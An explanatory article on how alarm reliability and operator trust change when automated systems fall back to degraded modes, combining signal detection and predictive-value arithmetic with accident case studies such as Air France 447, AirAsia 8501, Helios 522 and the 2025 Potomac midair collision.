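# Operator Trust and Alarm Reliability When Automation Falls Back to a Degraded Mode

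## Alarms, fallback modes and operators' trust: the basic terms

Many automated systems have a fallback mode, also known as a degraded mode, which they switch to when a sensor, a computer or a software model fails. In this mode, the system does less for the operator and guards against fewer of the operator's mistakes. The switch often affects the alarms too. An alarm can become more trustworthy or less so, go silent, or become active for the first time. Operators then have to judge how much to trust the alarm just as they take back part of the work.

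One example is the crash of an Indonesia AirAsia Airbus A320 in the Karimata Strait in December 2014, which killed all 162 people on board. The aircraft was cruising from Surabaya to Singapore when a fault in its rudder system recurred for the fourth time. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the flight recorder then shows a pattern like the one left by resetting the circuit breakers of two flight computers. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls went from Normal Law, the full set of computer rules that turn stick movements into control movements, to Alternate Law, a reduced set. In Normal Law, the computers keep the aircraft from stalling (losing lift because the wing meets the air at too steep an angle) by capping that angle, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Alternate Law has no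 such cap, but the pilot gets a stall warning, which is a cricket noise and a synthetic voice calling "STALL". Apart from a one-second pause, the warning sounded for the last three minutes of the flight while the first officer mostly held his stick fully back, the opposite of what recovery requires.

The warning was correct. Both pilots had practised responding to the first signs of a stall in a simulator, but according to KNKT, no airline pilot trained for a stall this deep. The airline also had not taught them to recover an A320 from extreme attitudes, because according to a training manual, the aircraft's protections made such training unnecessary, but the fallback mode removes those protections.

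### The operator, the mode and the alarm

Engineers say that a pilot watching an autopilot is exercising supervisory control. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes this as a role in which the human sets high-level goals, monitors the system and intervenes only if necessary. The operator is the person in that role, such as a pilot, driver, ship's officer, control-room worker or someone overseeing an AI agent.

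The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research report *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) uses "degraded" for anything from a minor loss of function to complete failure. It finds that deteriorating sensors can mislead operators about the state of the plant, and that failed automation can leave operators doing its work by hand. "Degraded mode" is a narrower term for a state with fewer functions or protections, which a system enters because some part of it has failed or is no longer trustworthy. A sensor can degrade without any change of mode, in which case the operator gets bad data without being warned.

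An alarm is a signal to the operator that the system has detected a hazardous condition. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance for aircraft makers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses "alert" as the general term and "warning" only for alerts that require immediate awareness and response. Outside the cockpit, people mostly use "alarm" and "warning" interchangeably.

The same guidance defines a false alert as an incorrect one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. Researchers who study detection use "false alarm" more broadly, for any alarm that sounds when the condition it reports is absent, whether or not anything has failed. The broader sense is better for thinking about operators, because they hear the same sound either way. A nuisance alarm is one that sounds when the system is working as designed but the circumstances call for no action, as when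 a smoke detector responds to real smoke from burnt toast.

### What a detector gets right and wrong

When a hazard is present, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When no hazard is present, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct silence (called a "correct rejection" in the literature). Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 students an aid for detecting human figures in photographs from a simulated surveillance drone. Over 100 trials the aid produced 21 hits, 11 misses, 9 false alarms and 59 correct silences. Its hit rate was therefore 21 out of 32, or 66%, and its false alarm rate was 9 out of 68, or 13%.

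Detectors make these errors because safe and dangerous states can produce the same sensor readings. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment, starts from that overlap. In one of Douer and Meyer's experiments, participants played a factory inspector who had to pick out defective items, shown on screen as rectangles. Defective items were taller on average, but the two groups' heights overlapped, so a rectangle of medium height could belong to either. An automatic classifier also judged each item and showed its judgment with a red or green light.

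Any such detector can be described by its sensitivity and its threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average readings divided by the standard deviation within each group. The threshold is the reading above which the detector gives an alarm. Douer and Meyer's weaker classifier, with a d′ of 1, caught 69% of the defective items and wrongly flagged 31% of the good ones. Their better one, with a d′ of 2.3, caught 87% of the defective items and wrongly flagged 13% of the good ones.

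Raising sensitivity takes a better sensor or algorithm. The threshold is only a setting, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With its threshold lowered by half a standard deviation, the weaker classifier would catch 84% of the defects but flag 50% of the good items, assuming the theory's bell curves.

Where to put it depends on how rare the hazard is and on what each error costs. The theory expresses the threshold as a ratio, β: how many times likelier a reading must be under "hazard" than under "no hazard" before an alarm is worth giving. With p for the base rate, meaning how often the hazard occurs at all, the best value is

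β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct silence − value of a false alarm) / (value of a hit − value of a miss)]

In the factory experiment, 40% of the items were defective. Participants gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for passing a bad one, so the threshold is 0.6/0.4 × 2/3 = 1. For a hazard that occurs once in a thousand checks, the first factor, the odds against a hazard, is 999. An alarm set by that factor alone would sound only on overwhelming evidence. Safety alarms have much lower thresholds because a miss can kill people and a false alarm usually wastes a few seconds, but these lower thresholds regularly produce false alarms.

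### How much an alarm is worth

Operators do not see hit rates. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that what people can pick up from experience, more or less accurately, is how often an alarm turns out to be true and how often silence does. The first of these is the positive predictive value (PPV), the second the negative predictive value (NPV):

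PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms)

NPV = correct silences / (correct silences + misses)

With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, the same quantities are

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

Schuler and Yang's aid had a PPV of 70% and an NPV of 84%. The base rate p appears in both formulas, so both values depend on how common hazards are as well as on the detector. Suppose a very good detector catches 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm on only 2% of safe checks, and that 100 checks in 100,000 are hazardous.

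| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 99 hits | 1 miss | 100 |
| Hazard absent | 1,998 false alarms | 97,902 correct silences | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 5% of the alarms are true, even though the detector catches 99% of dangerous cases and gives false alarms in only 2% of safe ones, because safe checks outnumber dangerous ones by about a thousand to one. If the hazard were 100 times more common, at 10,000 checks in 100,000, the same detector would give 9,900 hits and 1,800 false alarms, a PPV of 85%. A fallback mode can shift the base rate in this way, so PPV must be calculated separately for each mode.

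Silence becomes less reliable as faults become more common, even though alarms become more reliable. Manzey and colleagues varied only the base rate of faults in their laboratory task, which produced PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9 and NPVs from 0.98 down to 0.41. When faults were most common, nearly every alarm was correct, but a fault was present more than half the time when no alarm sounded.

### Acting on an alarm, and on its absence

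An operator therefore has to judge both what an alarm means and what its silence means. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) analysed the two responses as compliance and reliance, terms researchers still use. Compliance is taking the required action when an alarm sounds. Reliance is taking no action because the alarm is silent. Meyer's example is a simplified cockpit system that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies by dealing with the ice when the warning comes on, and relies on the system by giving ice no thought while the warning stays off. The distinction and the terms come from an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), whose results suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions.

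According to Meyer, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance. The evidence for such a clean separation is mixed. Manzey and colleagues list several studies that support it and several that contradict it. In one of the contradicting studies, which Meyer later co-wrote, false alarms affected both compliance and reliance.

Compliance need not be immediate. Some alarms come with alarm validity information, which is other data the operator can use to check them. Schuler and Yang distinguish blind compliance, such as leaving the building as soon as the smoke detector rings, from verified compliance, such as looking for smoke first. Checking takes time away from other work, and sometimes there is nothing to check against, as in Manzey and colleagues' example of the in-flight icing alert. The pilot must then rely on the PPV, or on some impression of it.

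Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their model, beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on the intention if circumstances allow, which they often do not. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or may be so confident in their own skill that they leave it off. (Lee and See use "reliance" for any dependence on automation, a wider sense than Meyer's.) Too much trust for what the system can do leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse.

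Douer and Meyer infer trust from behaviour. Someone who ignores the classifier will use the same cutoff for calling a rectangle defective whether the light is red or green. Someone who trusts it will call a much shorter rectangle defective when the light is red, so the gap between the two cutoffs measures how much weight the person gives the classifier. Participants who were poor at telling the rectangles apart and had the better classifier should have kept their cutoffs 3.9 units apart, but the actual gap averaged 2.0. They gave a classifier much more accurate than themselves roughly half the weight they should have, although the experiment cannot show whether the reason was low trust or overconfidence in their own judgement.

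### Why a true alarm goes unanswered

Investigators face the same difficulty whenever they find that an operator failed to act properly on a correct alarm. The operator may have missed the alarm because of noise, workload or a competing signal. The operator may have perceived it but not believed it, which is wrongful dismissal. Or the operator may have accepted that something was wrong but misidentified the condition or chosen the wrong action.

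These failures need different remedies, and the American certification rules for cockpit alerts provide for all of them. For perception, the rule as given in FAA (2022) requires warnings to reach the crew through at least two senses. For belief, it requires a design that minimises the effects of false and nuisance alerts. According to FAA guidance, frequent alerts of this kind lower the crew's confidence, so they may ignore a real one. For the response, the guidance calls for every alert to give the crew the information they need to identify the condition and work out what to do about it.

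The AirAsia accident shows signs of all three. Both pilots were moving their sticks at once, and the aircraft added their inputs. A "DUAL INPUT" voice message is meant to alert pilots to this, but the stall warning suppressed it, so the crew never heard it. They evidently did hear the stall warning, because KNKT found that when it first sounded, the first officer's stick moved forward for two seconds and the warning stopped. Later the captain told him to switch the source of the airspeed data, possibly because he suspected the instruments. The captain also kept calling "pull down", a contradictory order, and the first officer mostly responded by pulling. KNKT suggests that the pilots may not have recognised the stall because they had learned to expect one with the nose high, and the nose was close to level for much of the descent. If so, the problem was more a wrong response than a disbelieved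 alarm, but the recordings can't confirm this because they captured only what the pilots said and did with the controls.

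## How a change of mode alters what an alarm means

On the AirAsia flight, the switch from Normal Law to Alternate Law removed the computers' protection against stalls and left the crew depending on a warning. A mode change can alter an alarm's meaning in four other ways. The fault that triggered the fallback can also affect the alarm. The new mode may inhibit the alarm, meaning that design logic keeps it silent in certain conditions. The same sound may stand for different hazards in different modes. The hazard can also become more or less common. Some of these changes make an alarm more believable and others less, so an operator who knows only that the system is in a fallback mode cannot tell whether to trust its alarms more or less than before.

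### The alarm takes over from a lost protection

An A320 flying in Normal Law should almost never stall, so a stall warning would probably come from a faulty sensor. In Alternate Law the aircraft can stall, so the same warning is much more likely to be true.

The larger A330 has a similar arrangement. According to the French investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), the A330 operating Air France Flight 447 dropped to an alternate law before it stalled over the Atlantic, and the crew never diagnosed the stall.

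Pilots almost never hear a true stall warning while the protection is working, so years of flying in Normal Law cannot show them how reliable the warning is in Alternate Law. Most of what they know about it comes from training, where they usually expect to hear it.

### The fault reaches the alarm as well

A system often enters a fallback mode because some of its data have become unreliable. If an alarm depends on the same data, its hit rate and false alarm rate can change just as the operator starts to need it.

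On Flight 447, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The measured airspeeds no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls went to alternate law. The A330's stall warning relies mainly on other sensors, which measure the wing's angle to the airflow. But the angle that triggers the warning varies with the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound), which the computers derive partly from the Pitot pressure. The warning was therefore only partly independent of the fault. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the link between fault and warning was more direct, because bad readings from a single angle sensor set off a false stall warning.

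A shared fault can leave an alarm sounding continuously, silence it, or make it sound more or less at random. In each case the alarm is as likely to sound when the hazard is absent as when it is present, so the operator can't use the alarm or its silence to judge whether the hazard is present. A message that names the failed sensor is little help unless the operator knows which alarms use that sensor.

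### Inhibition makes silence uninformative

On January 29, 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River beside Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), concludes that the jet's collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, operated as designed but was ineffective because of its criteria for activating alarms and because the most urgent ones do not sound near the ground.

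TCAS II gives two kinds of alarm. A traffic advisory is a voice message, "Traffic, Traffic", which prompts the pilots to look for another aircraft. A resolution advisory is a command such as "Climb, Climb", which pilots must follow promptly even if it contradicts air traffic control. Wagner (2026), one of the board's investigators, explains in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that a traffic advisory normally progresses to a resolution advisory if the threat increases. So pilots who hear only "Traffic, Traffic" usually have some reason to think the danger is not growing.

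When a descending aircraft passes below 900 feet, TCAS II switches to a mode labelled "TA ONLY" and stops giving resolution advisories. In a climb, they stay off until 1,100 feet. Below 400 feet in a descent, the voice message stops too, leaving only yellow text on a display. "TA ONLY" is a planned restriction, not a response to a failure, but like a fallback mode it leaves the crew with fewer protections than before.

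The designers chose these altitudes to limit nuisance alarms. With the original settings, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off triggered resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders, the radio units that reply to TCAS, can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, making it possible to filter out many of these alarms, but according to the NTSB, nobody adjusted the altitudes.

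The jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. It stayed active until the impact, and no resolution advisory followed. The crew were trained to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. When the advisory came, the captain was turning onto the final approach, while the first officer was checking that the approach was stable and probably watching an aircraft about to take off from an intersecting runway. One second earlier, the controller had asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. If the jet's pilots took this in, it would have suggested that the helicopter would avoid them.

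Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about the altitude limits, and only one could give the limit that applied in this accident, although it was in the company's manual. The sample is small, and the answers do not show what the accident crew knew. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the board's human-performance investigator, Bramble (2026), judged that the crew probably did not realize how serious the conflict was until just before impact, and would probably have taken avoiding action earlier if a resolution advisory had sounded.

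To test whether lower limits would have helped, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each version of the system, varying the errors in the tracking data. The simulation did not represent the size of the aircraft, so the researchers counted near midair collisions, in which the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Allowing resolution advisories down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near midair collision by more than 65% with TCAS II and by more than 90% with ACAS Xa, its approved successor. With its present limits, which match those of TCAS II, ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but no resolution advisory.

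These results depend on the assumption that pilots follow every resolution advisory, starting five seconds after it sounds. They also cover a single encounter, so they cannot show how many needless commands lower limits would produce at busy airports. TCAS II already gives many resolution advisories when pilots are keeping clear of each other by sight, and pilots and controllers often regard these as nuisances. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits and require them only if they prove safe.

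The navigation app on the helicopter crew's tablets also had an inhibition. It could give traffic alerts, but its voice alerts stop below 250 feet above the ground. According to the board's reconstruction, the app could have given an alert 48 seconds before the collision, when the helicopter was nine feet above that limit. The crew would not have heard it, because their helmets could not receive sound from the tablets.

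Inhibiting an alarm sets both its hit rate and its false alarm rate to zero. Its negative predictive value (NPV) is then one minus the base rate, which the operator would know without a detector.

### One sound for two hazards

On August 14, 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca, Cyprus, and its cabin failed to pressurise as it climbed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the Greek investigators' findings, one direct cause of the accident was that the crew had not noticed that the cabin-pressure control was set to manual.

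According to FlightGlobal's *Similarity of alarm sounds highlighted as Greek accident probe focuses on failure*, the 737 sounds an intermittent horn when the cabin altitude, the height at which outside air would be as thin as the air in the cabin, rises above 10,000 feet. On the ground, the aircraft used the same sound to warn of incorrect take-off settings.

According to flight data recorder timings on the aviation site Code7700, the horn sounded as the aircraft climbed through 12,040 feet. About a minute and a half later, at almost 16,000 feet, the captain called the airline's operations centre and reported a take-off configuration warning. The official summary by the Greek accident board, AAIASB (2006), also records this call.

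A take-off warning cannot be correct in an aircraft that is already climbing, so once the pilots had identified the horn as a take-off warning, they would naturally have concluded that it was faulty. EASA (2009), the European aviation regulator, described them as having taken it for a false warning. The alarm was correct, but the crew gave it the meaning it had in another phase of flight. The thin air may also have begun to affect their judgement, since lack of oxygen later incapacitated them. The aircraft flew on under automatic control and circled near Athens until it ran out of fuel, and all 121 people on board died.

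The Helios accident called into question the assumptions that had allowed one horn to serve both purposes, and led to changes in the 737's cockpit, according to the FAA's accident summary, *Boeing 737-300*. A 737 incident in July 2018 went very differently. The horn sounded as the aircraft climbed through 13,500 feet between Sydney and Melbourne. ATSB's *Cabin altitude warning highlights the importance of checklist management* (2019) describes how the pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the first officer saw that the air supply switches were off and corrected them. Comparing two flights is not enough to determine how much of the difference was due to design, training or the publicity the Helios accident had received.

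The controllers' conflict alert at Reagan National had a similar weakness. It uses three algorithms, some based on where aircraft are predicted to go and others on where they are now. The controller gets the same sound and flashing "CA" whichever one detects a conflict, and has to work out how urgent the problem is. The NTSB recommended alerts that reflect the severity of the conflict.

### The hazard becomes more or less common

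The same conflict alert shows what happens when the base rate changes. Controllers at the airport heard it often. In the half hour before the collision, it could be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions, although a single alert could span several of them. The NTSB cites a 2007 study by Allendoerfer and colleagues of 607 such alerts, in which controllers at airports and their approach facilities did not respond to 44% of alerts. It also gives an estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisances, so between one in eight and one in five require action.

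That average covers very different situations. According to Bramble, only 5% to 7% of aircraft arriving from the south landed on runway 33, where the PSA jet was heading. A helicopter following the east bank of the river at 200 feet, the maximum height on its route, would pass about 75 feet below an aircraft approaching that runway. Controllers routinely moved arriving aircraft to runway 33 to make room for departures. When they did, real conflicts with helicopters on that stretch must have become more likely, but the alert looked and sounded the same.

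The size of this change is unknown, because the NTSB does not break the nuisance rate down by runway. On the night of the accident, the controller did respond to the alert, about six seconds after it began, once he had finished dealing with another helicopter. Still, the case shows that an alarm's record over a whole shift can be a poor guide to what it means in one configuration.

A fallback mode can shift the base rate just as a change of runway does, though a change of runway is a normal operation. The hazard may become more common because the conditions that caused the fault, such as the icing around Flight 447, can themselves be dangerous, and because the operator may have to do by hand what the automation did before. A fallback that slows or stops a machine may instead make the hazard rarer, and each alarm would then be less likely to be true even if the detector worked as well as before.

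### Calculating an alarm's worth in each mode

All of these changes, apart from a sound with two meanings, act on three quantities: the hit rate h, the false alarm rate f and the base rate p. The PPV for each mode m is

PPV in mode m = h·p / (h·p + f·(1 − p))

using the values of h, f and p that apply in that mode. For a sound with two meanings, the calculation has to be done separately for each hazard.

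Whether to respond also depends on what each mistake costs. Let C_f be the cost of a needless response and C_m the cost of a missed hazard, assuming that a correct response prevents the harm. Responding to an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − PPV) × C_f, because the response is needless whenever the alarm is false. Ignoring it has an expected cost of PPV × C_m. Responding is therefore cheaper when

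PPV > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

An operator who knew the PPV and the costs but could not check the alarms would respond to every alarm if the PPV was above this threshold and to none if it was below. Manzey and colleagues note that researchers call this extreme responding.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system. In normal mode the hazard is present in one check in 1,000, and the detector catches 95% of hazards with a false alarm rate of 1%. In the fallback mode the hazard is present in one check in 20. The detector still catches 95% of hazards, but its false alarm rate has risen to 5%. The system spends 99% of its time in normal mode. Over a million checks, the operator would hear these alarms:

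| | Checks | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mode | 990,000 | 941 | 9,890 | 9% |
| Fallback mode | 10,000 | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| Both together | 1,000,000 | 1,416 | 10,365 | 12% |

The detector is worse in the fallback mode. An alarm is 95 times as likely when the hazard is present as when it is absent in normal mode, but only 19 times as likely in the fallback mode. The probability that an alarm is correct, its positive predictive value (PPV), still rises from 9% to 50% because the hazard is 50 times as common in the fallback mode.

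An operator who pools all these alarms will conclude that about 12% are true. This is close to the figure for normal mode, because normal mode produces 92% of the alarms. If a missed hazard is four times as bad as a needless response, the operator should respond when the chance that an alarm is true exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. An operator who relies on the pooled estimate of 12% will therefore ignore the alarm, which is right in normal mode but wrong in the fallback mode, where half the alarms are true.

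If a needless response counts as a loss of one unit and a missed hazard as a loss of four, ignoring all 950 alarms in the fallback mode loses 1,900 units, because 475 hazards go unanswered. Responding to all of them loses 475 units. Responding to every alarm in both modes would be worse than ignoring them all, because the needless responses in normal mode would lose 9,890 units, against 3,762 for ignoring those alarms. The policy with the smallest loss is to ignore the alarm in normal mode and respond to it in the fallback mode, which is possible only for an operator who knows which mode is active.

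With these numbers, pooling leads to the wrong choice in the fallback mode only if the threshold lies between 12% and 50%, where a miss is between one and about seven times as harmful as a needless response. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the threshold would be about 1% and the operator should respond in both modes. Many safety alarms are like this, so the operator should respond to them even when they are probably false. The exceptions are alarms that call for a response that is itself dangerous, such as a sudden descent close to the ground. This arithmetic shows only the consequences of pooling, and experiments are needed to find out how far people actually pool their experience across modes.

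### When the alarm carries almost no information

As in the example, alarms may deserve more trust in a fallback mode, but this does not hold if the fault has also damaged the detector.

Keep the fallback mode's base rate of 5%, but suppose that the failed sensor also feeds the alarm, which now sounds in 50% of hazardous checks and 48% of safe ones. These figures are illustrative too. The PPV is

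0.50 × 0.05 / (0.50 × 0.05 + 0.48 × 0.95) = 5.2%

In the fallback mode, the chance that an alarm signals a real hazard is about 5.2%, barely above the 5% chance of a hazard before any alarm and well below the 20% threshold. Over the 10,000 checks in this mode, an operator following the simple rule would respond to 4,810 alarms, of which only 250 were true. The needless responses would cost 4,560 units, while the responses to true alarms would prevent losses of 1,000 units.

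Silence from the failed detector is as uninformative as its alarm. In the fallback mode, a hazard is present in about 0.3% of silent checks with the working detector and 4.8% with the failed one, which misses half of all hazards. The operator should disregard the alarm but still has to deal with a hazard that is 50 times more common than in normal mode, and so needs another way to detect it, such as an instrument that does not use the failed sensor.

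Without such an instrument, the operator has to decide from the base rate. At 5%, with these losses, carrying on has a lower expected loss than acting against the hazard at every check. If the base rate in the fallback mode were 30%, acting at every check would have the lower expected loss, whether or not the alarm was sounding.

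## Air France 447: a correct stall warning in a fallback mode

The stall warning on Air France Flight 447 gave no false alarms. According to the BEA, each time it sounded, the angle of attack (the wing's angle to the oncoming air) was above the warning's threshold. Its only errors were misses. When the airspeed data it depended on failed, it stopped sounding even though the angle was still too high. At one point it sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and nobody in the cockpit mentioned it.

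The aircraft, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, had left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of May 31, 2009. At about 2:02 a.m. UTC, it was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in charge. The copilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 807 hours on the type, and the one monitoring, in the left-hand seat, had 4,479. Investigators recovered both flight recorders from the sea floor almost two years after the crash. The recorders captured the movements of the aircraft, the sticks and the thrust levers, but not the airspeed on the right-hand display. What the pilots believed has to be inferred.

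### Normal law and alternate law

The A330's control laws work much like those of the A320 in the AirAsia accident. Normal law limits the aircraft's angle of attack, pitch, bank, speed and load factor (the force on the structure, in multiples of the aircraft's weight). If a pilot holds the stick fully back with too little thrust for level flight, the aircraft descends without stalling.

Alternate law keeps the load factor limit but drops the angle of attack limit, which leaves the stall warning as the main defence against a stall.

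Normal and alternate law feel much alike in pitch. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot must pull further back to hold altitude as the speed drops. An A330 in alternate law needs no extra pull and, with too little thrust, would slow into a stall without any stick input. The BEA thinks this may have helped to hide the approaching stall from the pilot flying. He would have noticed the change of law more in roll, where the stick now moved the surfaces directly. He spent much of the first 40 seconds trying to stop a rocking motion that his own inputs kept going.

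The computers compare three separately measured airspeeds and normally use the middle one. If one strays too far from the others, they discard it. They switch to alternate law if the remaining two then disagree, or if the value in use drops by more than 30 knots in a second. A sudden drop triggered the switch on Flight 447.

The crew received no message that the airspeeds had failed these checks. The central display showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the protections. The speed display also lost its red-and-black strip, which marks the speed at which the stall warning sounds, and the A330 does not show pilots the angle of attack. According to the BEA, this left the sound of the warning as the only unambiguous part of the alarm.

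### When the warning sounds and when it stops

The stall warning sounds when the highest valid reading of the angle of attack exceeds a threshold. This threshold is constant up to about Mach 0.3, declines steadily to about Mach 0.75 and then drops more steeply, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle at high Mach numbers.

In cruise at Mach 0.8, the aircraft normally flies only about 1.5 degrees below the threshold. The margin looks larger on the speed display, at around 40 knots, because a change of one degree at that height corresponds to about 25 knots, compared with about 5 knots during take-off and approach. A gust in cruise can therefore set off the warning while the airspeed is still far above the stall warning speed.

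Failed airspeed data can silence the stall warning. The computers set the warning's angle-of-attack threshold from the highest valid Mach number. If ice blocks all three Pitot probes, the measured Mach number drops sharply and the threshold rises to a value meant for slow flight. The warning then stays silent at angles of attack that are too high for the aircraft's real speed.

The warning also stops if all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work, so the computers treat their readings as invalid below that speed. The designers meant this rule to prevent spurious warnings, but it works only if a low measured airspeed means the aircraft is slow. In a deep stall, the air comes from far below the nose, and the forward-facing Pitot probes read much too low. The last values recorded on Flight 447 were a ground speed of 107 knots and a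 descent rate of 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots. Ignoring wind, the aircraft was still moving at roughly 150 knots.

### From the first warning to the last

The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and the automatic thrust soon after. The pilot flying said "I have the controls" and pulled back on the stick while correcting a roll to the right. The nose rose to 11 degrees and the aircraft began to climb, reaching 7,000 feet per minute. According to a later simulation, if he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left and barely changed height.

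The stall warning sounded for 0.9 seconds at 2:10:10 and for 0.4 seconds at 2:10:13. The BEA calculates that it should have continued for about two more seconds and then sounded again for another two. It probably stopped early because the blocked probes made all three measured Mach numbers so low that the warning threshold jumped to about 10 degrees. "What is that?" the monitoring pilot asked. At 2:10:16 he said that they had lost the speeds, and then "alternate law protections".

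The pilot not flying noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36 the left-hand display showed the correct airspeed again, 223 knots, which was about 50 knots slower than before the climb.

At 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet and an angle of attack of about 6 degrees, the stall warning came on and stayed on. The pilot flying moved the thrust levers to full power and pulled the stick back. Two seconds later the aircraft began to vibrate, probably from buffet, the shaking that disturbed airflow causes as a wing nears a stall. Within another four seconds the buffet had probably reached a level that Airbus test pilots regard as a deterrent to going further.

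About 15 seconds after the warning came on, all three airspeed displays were working and showed 185 knots, so the crew had correct airspeeds for most of the time the warning was sounding. The flight controls stayed in alternate law. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall while the pilot flying was still pulling back on the sidestick.

The captain returned at 2:11:42. Within seconds the measured airspeeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped. The aircraft was falling through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The warning came back ten times before the recordings ended at 2:14:28, when the aircraft hit the sea.

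### A warning that punished the right action

In those last three minutes, the stall warning could start when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and stop when he mistakenly raised it. With the nose high, the measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, so the angle-of-attack readings were invalid and the warning was silent. When the nose came down, the air met the probes more nearly head-on, the measured airspeeds rose, and at least one angle-of-attack reading became valid again. The warning then sounded because the angle was still far above the threshold.

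If a stall warning starts when a pilot pushes the stick forward, the pilot has reason to think the push was a mistake. At least twice, the pilot flying responded to the returning warning by pulling back, and the warning stopped. It is unclear whether he had concluded that pushing forward was wrong, since he had been pulling back for most of the time before the warning began to behave this way.

The reversal cannot explain how the aircraft came to stall, because the warning behaved as a pilot would expect for the 54 seconds before the reversal began. By the time the warning first stopped, it was probably too late to recover, since every valid angle-of-attack reading for the rest of the flight was at least 35 degrees. The silence probably did the most harm to the captain's understanding, because he had missed the start of the emergency, came in just as the warning stopped, and then heard it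 come and go among other sounds. The BEA asked Europe's aviation regulator to review how the warning works at very low measured airspeeds.

### Why the crew did not recover

The BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), a summary issued a year before the final report, noted that neither copilot had mentioned the warning or formally identified the stall, but did not explain why. The BEA then assembled a group of pilots, investigators, a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science to study the crew's behaviour. The group inferred its explanations from control movements and a few short remarks.

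The crew may never have registered the stall warning. An altitude alert, the C-chord, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the loss of the autopilot and the sustained stall warning. One of the pilots pressed the illuminated Master Caution button, perhaps to silence the alert, but that required the unlit button next to it. The BEA, citing laboratory work on alarms that go unheard during demanding visual tasks, does not rule out that the crew failed to identify the stall warning. The monitoring pilot was also busy calling the captain back. In its summary of the accident, the Flight Safety Foundation omits this possibility and says that the crew either thought the warnings were spurious or mistook the buffet for a sign of overspeed.

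The use of full thrust suggests that the pilot flying did hear the warning. The procedure at the time was to reduce the angle of attack and apply full thrust together, and the BEA thinks the warning probably prompted him to apply the thrust. He had reduced thrust four seconds before the warning sounded, so he may have thought the reduction had caused it and restored the power, which would still have been a response to the warning. If he was responding to it, he followed the thrust part of the procedure but increased the angle of attack instead of reducing it. Pilots practised this procedure at low altitude, where they expected to lose little height. Near 38,000 feet the engines had too little power in reserve, and only lowering the nose would have worked.

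Another explanation is that the pilot flying believed the aircraft could not stall. He would then have lacked mode awareness, the knowledge of which mode is active and what the system will and will not do in it. The monitoring pilot had seen the message about the change of law, because he read it out 35 seconds before the sustained warning. But when the first brief warnings sounded, he may still have thought they were in normal law, where a stall warning would make little sense. The recording does not show whether the pilot flying noticed the change or understood what it meant.

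Those brief warnings may also have made the sustained one less believable. Together they lasted barely a second, because the same fault that caused the loss of the airspeed readings also cut them short. The BEA interprets the monitoring pilot's "What is that?" to mean that he thought the warning irrelevant, not that he failed to recognise it. Three words are weak evidence for that interpretation, and he may not even have been talking about the warning.

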